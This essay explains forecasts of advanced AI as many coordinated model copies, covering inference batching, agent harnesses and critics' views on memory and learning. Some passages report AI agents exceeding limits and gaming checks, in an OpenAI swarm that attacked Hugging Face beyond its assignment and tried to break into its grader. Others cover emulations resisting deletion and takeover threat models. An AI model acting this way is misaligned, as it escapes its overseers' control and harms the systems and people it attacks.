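# Advanced AI as many coordinated copies of human-level agents: the forecasts and the objections

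## How one trained model becomes many workers

Several influential forecasts describe powerful artificial intelligence as a very large number of copies of one highly capable program, working fast and working together. The best-known name for this idea is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Critics reply either that today's systems lack things any workforce needs, such as a memory that lasts from one day to the next, or that so many copies would still produce much less than a country does. Both sides base their arguments on how present systems run, so this section explains that first.

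### Weights, tokens and the context window

The program is a large language model, a neural network that continues text. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using huge amounts of text and practice tasks, and the result is a large file. *Framing LLM Inference*, a guide to running such models, calculates that 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and load from a fast disk into the chips' memory in about 20 seconds. The weights then stay in that memory for as long as the service runs.

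A language model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The model takes the sequence so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer sequence back in to get the next token. Engineers call this process *inference*, as opposed to training. Because the draw is partly random, the same input can lead to different text on different runs.

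The *context window* is the most text, input and output combined, that a model can take into account at once. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, puts it at 200,000 tokens for current models and perhaps a million for the most advanced. Waites estimates that an academic paper takes up about 10,000 tokens, so a model asked to review thirty papers could not fit them all in the smaller window, even before writing its review.

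Training is the expensive part, and the developer pays for it once. The textbook illustrates the difference between training and running a model with a small one of 13 billion weights. Training it might take 40 gigabytes of memory for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the state of the procedure that adjusts them, and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Running it takes 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus some working memory for each conversation. The owner of a trained model can run another thousand copies without further training, given the chips and electricity, whereas a country that wants another thousand engineers has to educate each of them.

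### One agent's loop

A model alone only turns text into more text. To put it to work, developers run it inside a *harness*, software that supplies tools, stores notes and selects what enters the context window. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with its own task and its own text in its context window. An *agent* is a copy that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again.

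Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the harness of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. One of Bolin's examples is a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the page that introduces the project. Events then run in this order:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about which folders the agent may change, some details of the machine and, last, the user's request.
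2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a finished reply or a request for a tool. Here it is a request for a command that prints the current README.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the request and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened prompt to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request.

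One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. By the time the agent writes its closing message, the work is in the files it has edited, and the message only reports it. If the user replies that the diagram is missing something, the system adds the reply to the end of the history and starts the loop again with everything that came before it.

Nothing in this loop changes the weights. In *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, explains that chips read the weights during use but never write to them. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so Codex resends the history every time. Bolin explains that OpenAI chose this design partly to avoid storing the data of customers who forbid it. As a result, the total text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers reduce the repeated computation by saving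 the results for any opening stretch of text that exactly matches an earlier request. This is one reason the harness adds new material at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

A copy "remembers" only the text that someone sends back to it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, conclude that such an agent's apparent persistence depends on how a user selects, summarises or appends earlier output, and is not a property of the model itself. They also make the much larger claim that people should stop treating these systems as normal agents. The narrower point about persistence is hardly in dispute. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

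When a history grows too long for the context window, harnesses usually *compact* it, which means replacing it with a summary. In a small test, Waites forced a compaction after a single message and then asked the agent whether it had been through one. The agent said it had not. When asked about the summary in its window, it confidently and falsely said that the system had supplied the text at the outset as a briefing. Waites then added one line to the input giving the number of compactions so far, and the same model answered correctly. This is one anecdote about one agent, but the mechanism is general, because a copy has no memory of any history that the harness leaves out. Developers have built ways to give agents more lasting memory, from note files to searchable logs, and a later section discusses how well these work.

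Statelessness makes it easier to run many workers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that separates an agent into a log of past events, a harness, and a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the agent can run code and edit files). If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event, so the agent isn't tied to a particular machine. To run more agents, Anthropic's engineers only had to start more harnesses. By the same logic, two harnesses started from the same log would give two workers with an identical past, which no employer can arrange with humans.

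### Many copies on one set of chips

Many copies can share the same chips, and even a single set of weights in memory. To produce a token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory and compute with them. When they handle one conversation at a time, fetching takes far longer than computing, so the chips are mostly idle. Operators therefore use *batching*, which means fetching the weights once and using them to produce the next token of many conversations together.

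How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time for one such step, as long as fetching remains the bottleneck:

time per step = (B × K + P) / W

Here B is the number of conversations in the batch, P the size of the weights, W the rate at which the chips can read memory, and K the size of the cache for one conversation. The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the chips don't have to reprocess all of it for every new token. P appears once however large the batch is, so each conversation's share of it shrinks as others join. Each conversation still adds a full K because, as the research institute imec's *What is your GPU* explains, a batch can reuse the weights across users, but every user needs a separate cache.

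The textbook calculates speeds for a 13-billion-weight model on eight chips, with a cache of about 1.3 gigabytes per conversation. A single conversation gets about 240 tokens a second. Sixty-four conversations running together get about 3,760 a second in total, nearly sixteen times as much, although each runs more slowly than it would alone. These are theoretical maximums, and real systems are somewhat slower.

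For the largest models the stakes are higher. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope estimates that serving users one by one could cost a thousand times as much as serving them in batches. He compares the process to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds: requests that are ready get on, and late ones wait for the next departure. To find a sensible batch size he sets the time for fetching the weights equal to the time for computing with them, which gives

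B ≈ 300 × (total weights / weights active for one token)

The 300 is a ratio of computing speed to memory speed that has held roughly steady over several generations of chips. The fraction is there because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Pope sets it at eight, which gives 2,400 conversations, and he rounds this down to 2,000. This is only a rule of thumb, since his own figures for DeepSeek V3 (37 billion active weights out of 700 billion) would give more than 5,000. With 2,000 conversations, the system produces about 128,000 tokens a second, or close to 1,800 for each chip in his example of a 72-chip rack.

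Measurements give similar figures. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, a benchmark with runs from January to July 2026, reports 1,779 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 a second, or about 36 conversations per chip. (Such close agreement with Pope's estimate must be partly luck.) Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures DeepSeek published for its own service over one day in February 2025. An average of about 1,800 older chips produced 168 billion tokens of output, at 20 to 22 tokens a second per user, which is roughly 50 conversations per chip. So one modern chip, as part of a larger cluster, can run dozens of copies at once. The benchmark used short chats, however. An agent deep in a long task has a longer history and needs a bigger cache, so fewer such agents would fit on each chip.

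### Arranging several agents

In the simplest arrangement, the copies do not coordinate at all. A batch of two thousand conversations may come from two thousand unrelated users, and no copy can see what the others are doing. Most chatbot use works this way, and it would be enough for a good deal of useful work, such as translating a thousand separate documents or fixing a thousand unrelated bugs.

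When copies work on parts of the same job, something has to coordinate them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window, so that the plan survives if the window overflows. The lead agent then starts three to five helpers in parallel and gives each an objective, an output format and a boundary to its task. Each helper searches the web using its own context window and returns only its findings. The lead agent combines the findings, decides whether to start more helpers, and passes the result to another agent that adds citations. The helpers never see each other's work, and the lead agent waits for a whole group to finish before continuing. Vague instructions caused problems in early versions. When helpers received a short brief on the semiconductor shortage,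 one researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains.

Agents can also work as peers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. No agent was in charge. All 16 worked on one shared store of code, and an agent claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name, so the others had to choose a different one. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. The harness then opened a new session with an empty context window, so each new session had to rely on notes that earlier sessions had left in the shared files. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team took in 2 billion tokens and produced 140 million, for just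 under $20,000. The average session took in about a million tokens and wrote 70,000, which is consistent with a loop that keeps resending its own history.

Some systems mix the two designs. Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes a feature of Anthropic's coding product in which one session leads and assigns tasks, while team members also share a task list and message each other directly. In all of these designs, agents pass information to each other only as text or files, which take up part of the receiving agent's context window.

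### What the copies share, and what forecasts multiply

Copies of one model have the same weights, and therefore the same skills, knowledge from training, dispositions and quirks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, and its engineers changed the harness to compensate. The next model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer had the habit. Every copy of a model would share a trait like this, and better weights would remove it from all of them. But each copy has its own context window, which holds its current task, the history of its work so far and its notes. An agent that has spent a day learning its way around a company's files has the same weights as one that started a minute ago, and the new agent gains nothing from that day's work unless some of the text in the first agent's context reaches it.

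Forecasters estimate the size of this workforce by multiplying the number of copies that the available chips can run by each copy's speed and quality of work relative to a person's. As an invented example, 100,000 copies that each finish tasks ten times as fast as a skilled professional, and just as well, would do the work of a million professionals.

Converting a number of copies into a number of workers requires estimates of their speed and quality. A *worker equivalent* is the amount of running AI that does as much of a given task as one person working normal hours, and it may take several copies to supply one. Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents about fifteen times as many. The *speed multiplier* can refer to producing text or to finishing tasks. The second figure is usually lower because an agent also waits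 for tools, tests and other agents. Quality has no natural unit. If an agent wrote excellent code but lost track of its project every evening, a forecaster could not meaningfully count it as half an engineer. Multiplying copies by speed and quality gives the size of the workforce only if the last copy adds as much as the first.

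## The view that advanced AI will resemble a country of experts

### Amodei's definition

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" summarises a longer definition that Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence", which he considers vague and overhyped, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a model that probably resembles today's language models, though it might be several models working together, with these properties:

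1. It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct experiments or instruct people, and does so better than the most capable humans.
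3. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the physical world may hold it up.
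6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks, or "all work together in the same way humans would collaborate". Some groups of copies might get extra training for particular jobs.

Most of this list describes a single brilliant employee who works from home. The items on numbers and teamwork extend the description to a country of such employees. The definition includes only the kind of cooperation that people manage, which is more modest than some retellings. Quartz, covering a later essay by Amodei, wrote of millions of systems "coordinating flawlessly". The list has no separate item for memory, but the definition implies a good one, because Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence and an employee who spends several weeks on a task must remember in the third week what happened in the first.

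The figure of 10 to 100 times comes from a footnote in which Amodei compares the time a person needs to read or write a page with the time the systems of 2024 needed. Those systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, that writing speed is about 33 tokens a second, in line with the per-user speeds of the services in the previous section. The figure therefore describes how much faster the systems read and write text, not how much faster they finish tasks.

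Amodei's main evidence that many experts would achieve a great deal comes from biology, a field he has worked in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come ten or more times as often with many more talented researchers. A tiny number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, separate teams could pursue them at the same time. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, though he is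 "very skeptical" that it could fit 100 years into one.

The argument is reasonable, but it supports the value of exceptional researchers more clearly than the value of large numbers. If a handful of people make most of the discoveries, a million copies will help only if each is about as good as that handful. Delays also look more avoidable in hindsight, once everyone knows which of many odd facts about bacteria mattered. Amodei himself lists several things that would slow his country down, including the pace of experiments and the law, and a later section examines them.

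### Fifty million people

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks. He also asked readers to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears around 2027, with "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. A national security adviser assessing this country would want to know what it intends, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and how it would affect other countries' economies even if it were peaceful. Amodei thinks a competent report would probably describe it as the most serious national security threat in a century, and Fortune (2026) opened its coverage with that warning. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

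The essay gives the country's speed in three different ways. The repeated definition puts it at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", yet in the same sentence the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The 50 million experts in the country would equal 500 million if each did ten people's work, and 10 billion, more than everyone alive, if each worked at 200 times human speed. A charitable reading is that "hundreds" refers to producing text and "ten" to overall speed once waiting is included, but Amodei doesn't draw that distinction. He also doesn't derive the 50 million from the "millions" of copies in the definition. The number is an illustration, and the thought experiment works about as well with a tenth of it.

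Amodei's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive has changed less than one might expect. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and in January 2026 he wrote that it might be one to two years away. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered it likely if the established trend of more computing power yielding more capable models continued for another year or two.

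### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than large language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) discusses *emulations*, software models of human brains that would behave like the originals. Anyone with enough computers could copy an emulation and run it faster than a brain. Drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, Shulman describes an economy that might double every few weeks while wages for most jobs fall below what a human needs to live on.

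Shulman then describes how copies of one emulation could get more done than the same number of unrelated people. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert and productive, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. An owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, make the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. Both schemes need emulations that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he argues that economic and military competition would favour such groups. In a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied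 the argument to intelligent software in general. Language models already work partly in this way, since every session starts from the same saved state.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, collective superintelligence combines a great many lesser minds, and quality superintelligence thinks better than any human. Amodei's country depends mostly on speed and numbers, though each mind is also somewhat better than the best human minds. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) worked out in detail a society of emulations, most of them copies of a small number of unusually productive people.

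Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with merely human-like skills would threaten civilisation if they sought power and had "a population in the same ballpark as (or larger than) that of all humans". *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his estimate that the servers used to train the first human-level system could run up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. The post considers an AI takeover plausible but doubts that it would require so many copies. In a 2023 interview, Wiblin and Harris' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky called the prospect of so many copies an AI "population explosion".

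Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to AI research in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once a model can do an AI researcher's job, its owner can run a huge number of automated researchers, which might produce years of progress in much less time. By this stage forecasters were imagining copies of a trained model instead of a brain. They also had a definite reason to expect many copies, because training a model takes so much hardware that the developer can afterwards run many copies on it. Amodei's definition relies on the same reasoning.

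### The automated firm

Most of these writers imagine one capable individual and then many copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, thinks that even people who expect human-level AI soon focus too much on how clever each model will be. He thinks the collective advantages of digital workers matter more. He gives a 25 percent chance that his essay roughly describes real future firms.

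His argument starts with copying. Jeff Dean is one of Google's most admired engineers, but the company can employ only one of him. With AI workers, it could run a million copies of an engineer as good as he is, each with the judgement and unwritten knowledge that normally take a career to acquire. Google would pay to train the AI engineer only once, so it could afford far more training than any person gets, including the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy a whole team that had already proved itself and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

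Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knows his company of about 200,000 people through reports, dashboards and meetings. Patel imagines an AI chief executive whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and review every change to the code, so that the whole firm follows one consistent strategy. This "mega-Sundar" would start specialised copies of itself and later absorb what they had learned. The copies might share written summaries or their networks' internal numerical representations, or the firm might edit the central model's weights directly. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, since a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

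Patel also takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's point that excellent companies can't reproduce because they consist of people. A company made of software could copy itself, including its culture, and the most successful versions would spread. Even so, he doesn't think one firm must end up running the whole economy. A very large planner can lose touch with reality, and market profits and losses test its plans in a way it can't rig.

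Copying is the strongest part of this case, since anyone who has a model's weights can do it today. Merging has much less behind it. Patel's expectation that a firm will keep and share every scrap of what millions of copies learn depends on methods that the agents in the previous section, which exchange only text and files, don't have. (In a footnote he suggests that firms might prefer to keep some narrow channel between copies anyway, because squeezing an idea into few symbols forces some thought about what matters.)

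### Whether copies have conflicts of interest

Patel says that a firm run by copies would have no *principal-agent problem*, the trouble that arises when employees pursue aims other than their employer's. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, but they can still conflict if each cares about itself. Two copies of a perfectly selfish person would each want the last hour of computer time. Shulman's superorganism therefore needs members that care more about a shared aim than about their own survival, and he expects self-concerned emulations to try to escape deletion.

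Copies that start with a shared aim may not keep it. Shulman accepts that different experiences could make their values diverge, and he proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the saved state. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that copies adapted to different tasks may be impossible to combine into one mind that has all their adaptations, and that a single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A firm that keeps deleting its experienced workers would also innovate less. This is a problem for Patel, whose copies are supposed to learn different things and then combine what they have learned. Current language models avoid the problem because their weights stay fixed, but this also means they don't learn much on the job.

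Hanson also points out that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". As a small example, the helpers in Anthropic's research system duplicated each other's work even though they had no rival aims. Hanson notes that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. He grants that workers copied from one intensively trained original would find it somewhat easier to agree. Some of his objections may apply less to language models, because he was writing about emulated people, who would have human self-interest.

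Copies also seem to have cooperated very well in a real case. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says they acted essentially like a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. They attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the program that graded their work. On this description, the agents had few conflicts with each other but a serious one with their owner. Patel allows for a similar conflict in the AI-run firm he describes. He expects its principal-agent problem to be worse than today's, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the human shareholders would know almost nothing.

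So a weaker version of Patel's claim holds. Copies of one model probably have fewer conflicts among themselves than human colleagues do, if training has given them a common aim and they don't change much afterwards. That aim may still not be the one their owner intended.

### Five assumptions

The forecasts bundle together several claims that could be true or false separately.

| Assumption | What it requires | What follows if it is false |
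|---|---|---|
| Each copy is an expert | A copy does whole jobs, including ones that last for weeks, as well as a leading professional | The country produces a great deal of mediocre or unfinished work |
| Copies are cheap | An owner can run millions of them for less than equally good people would cost | Experts exist, but only in small numbers and for the most valuable problems |
| Copies are fast | They finish tasks, as well as text, many times faster than people | The country keeps its population and loses its lead in time |
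| Copies coordinate | They can divide a large job, pass on results and avoid working against each other | The country is a crowd of freelancers |
| Output grows with numbers | The millionth copy still finds useful work to do | Extra copies repeat each other's work or wait for experiments and data |

The writers' arguments depend on different parts of this table. Karnofsky's requires only ordinary human skill because he assumes such a large population of AIs. Patel's requires excellent coordination, but he says little about how fast each worker runs. Amodei makes a modest claim about coordination but assumes very high expertise, and speed as well.

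The assumptions also differ in how much damage a mistake would do. If copies turn out ten times slower than forecast, an owner can often compensate by running ten times as many, at least on work that divides neatly. A lack of expertise is much harder to make up for, since a thousand people who can't follow a proof can't do the work of one mathematician. If output stops growing with the number of copies, making them cheaper and more numerous barely helps.

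An unsigned note on a scholarly journal site, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, breaks down Amodei's picture in a similar way. It concludes that the use of digital tools is well advanced and superhuman speed is already real in some domains, while expert ability, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies remain significant obstacles. The note leaves out cost and the gains from running more copies. The forecasts are weaker without those two, because a few dozen geniuses in a datacenter would be closer to a research institute than to a country.

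### A society of different agents

A related view is that the workers need not be copies of one outstanding model. Tomašev and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), argue that general ability might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack general ability. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also expect a society of varied agents. On this view, advanced AI would resemble a city or a market, where a translator, a chemist and an accountant each do what the others can't.

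The theorists who forecast many copies already accept part of this view. Amodei allows for groups of copies with extra training in particular tasks, and Patel expects a good deal of specialisation. Patel thinks specialised copies would differ mainly in complex skills and unwritten know-how, and would share most factual knowledge because facts take up little room in a model. Hanson also gives a reason to expect specialisation, objecting that the best all-round emulation may be a poor choice for any particular job.

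If the agents are different models, no single one has to be a genius at everything, so the group could become very capable before any one model met Amodei's definition. But almost all of the group's ability then depends on how well the agents work together. Agents from different developers have different weights and instructions, and may serve owners who compete, so the case for expecting copies to cooperate doesn't apply to them. They would probably need something like the contracts and property rights that Hanson recommends. On the other hand, they are less likely than copies with identical weights to all make the same mistake at once.

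### The complaint that the picture is too tame

Some readers think Amodei's forecast is much too modest. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI write, one commenter wrote that Amodei seems to expect five to ten years of a million AIs that are slightly smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times faster. The commenter saw no reason for progress to stop at the level of top humans. If it doesn't, the number of copies may soon matter less than how capable each one is, and comparisons with a human country stop being useful.

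Amodei had anticipated this in two footnotes. In one he accepts that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but expects a smaller effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns once other things, such as experiments, limit progress. Another commenter replied that nobody can be confident of this, because the AIs would put many times more intellectual work into those bottlenecks than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, and might find ways round most of them. In the other footnote, which is partly a matter of preference, Amodei tells readers who find his predictions tame to "touch grass", and adds that tame is good, since the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb.

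The same dispute came up after the 2026 essay. In a review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a nation of geniuses in a datacenter would obviously use its abilities to make better AI and go straight into full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. A commenter on the review disagreed, arguing that once the geniuses were robustly smarter than people, they would see that building something much smarter than themselves was dangerous to them too, and would probably wait until they knew how to do it safely.

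Amodei's emphasis has shifted towards that of these critics. In 2024 he put the idea of AI building its successors in a footnote. By January 2026 it was part of his main argument, and he wrote that current AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave it as the first of two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. His second reason was the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

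In November, Amodei followed this up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate.

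None of this formally contradicts the prediction in the 2024 footnote that AI would keep getting smarter quickly while its effects outside AI research lagged behind. But it does weaken the country analogy as a long-term forecast. A country's population and its abilities are fairly stable, whereas the workers Amodei now describes may be helping to replace themselves with better ones. If so, the 50 million geniuses would be a stage that AI passes through, possibly quite fast, and the five assumptions would have to hold only during that stage.

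## The critics' case: missing memory, missing world models, and numbers that do not add up

The critics disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with Amodei. Some expect his country of geniuses to arrive, but later than he does. Others think that language models are the wrong technology for building it, or that even a million excellent workers would spend much of their time waiting for everyone else. Few of them say much about the cost or speed of copies. They mostly deny either the first of the five assumptions, that each copy can do a whole job as well as a leading professional, or the last, that output keeps growing as copies are added.

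### Learning on the job

Patel, who imagined a million copies of Jeff Dean, doubts that they will arrive soon. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast. He used them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better at first but would improve.

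He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. Language models can't do this, he says, because whatever a copy picks up during a session is lost when the session ends. He concludes that models may do many parts of a job tolerably well and still be unable to hold the job. He thinks that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

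Patel compares the problem to saxophone lessons. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. No instructions would be good enough, yet they are all a user can give to a fresh copy of a model. Models do learn within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but it starts to catch his style after he has rewritten a few paragraphs. It loses what it learned when the session ends. In his experience, compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, doesn't solve this. Claude Code has often undone an improvement that he had worked hard with it to find, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

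Patel rejects the date of Amodei's forecast but accepts most of the rest. He gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. After that, he expects something more powerful than a country of separate experts, because copies in different jobs could pool what they learn. In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly, even without further advances in its algorithms.

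Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led self-driving at Tesla, is more specific about the missing faculty. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025, he compares the context window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. According to Patel, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. In a live conversation, its cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy thinks people can move things from working memory into long-term memory because some process during sleep distils the day's experience into the brain, a stage that language models lack.

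One obvious remedy is to have a model write reflections on its day and then train it on them. Karpathy doubts that this works as it stands. Each reflection looks sensible by itself, but ten reflections on the same book chapter come out nearly the same, just as ChatGPT seems to have only about three jokes. He calls these outputs "silently collapsed", and a model trained on too much of its own output gets worse. He thought the problems were tractable and that agents good enough to employ as interns were about ten years away.

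Karpathy has since changed his mind about how well agents write code. In the interview he complained that coding agents were no net help with nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, because they kept misreading its unusual design. In January 2026 he wrote on X that within a few weeks he had gone from doing about 80 percent of his coding by hand, with autocomplete, to leaving about 80 percent to agents. This change does not affect his point about memory, since those agents still began every session from the same weights.

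Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor memory is part of a deeper fault. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he argues that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn from one task helps them too little with the next. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who does very well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He also disputes the goal of building an AI that already knows how to do every job, since people don't know that either and learn jobs as needed. He instead pictures superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn to be a programmer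 or a doctor. He expects current methods to go some distance and "then peter out", and thinks an AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever has a stake in this conclusion because his company exists to pursue a different technical approach, just as Amodei has a stake in the opposite conclusion. Sutskever's example of the 15-year-old also conflicts more with Amodei's definition than Patel's example of the editor does. Amodei's geniuses start out knowing most fields, whereas Sutskever's would need trial and error in each job before they were much use.

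### Whether broad training and long contexts are enough

Two readers who largely agreed with Patel's essay replied to it in detail. One had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and seriously disagreed with Patel only about continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. This reader gave it a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, arguing that AI programmers as good as those in the scenario would speed up the necessary research. A crude version might come first, with developers retraining the model every week, and then every day, on records of its work.

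The other reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks Patel mistakes a difference of degree for a difference of kind. Greenblatt guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error training that developers already use. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples for each improvement, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt also doubts that memory is usually what limits agents. In mid-2025, agents failed to match software engineers who had only three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn a job.

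Greenblatt adds a calculation that helps explain why both sides expect so much from a solution. He estimates that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and expects training runs to reach 10^27 before long, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much per operation as a person does could get thousands of lifetimes of learning from a single run. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, because an AI that matched them would already be vastly superhuman.

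In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a forum copy of his notes, Patel observes that AI companies pay for elaborate practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't imminent if they won't. But the practice could be worthwhile even if models could learn on the job, because a company that runs a million copies may find it cheaper to teach all of them Excel once than to let each one work it out. Amodei answers that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. OpenAI's early model GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, and its successor improved because its training text was much broader. He expects practice tasks to work the same way.

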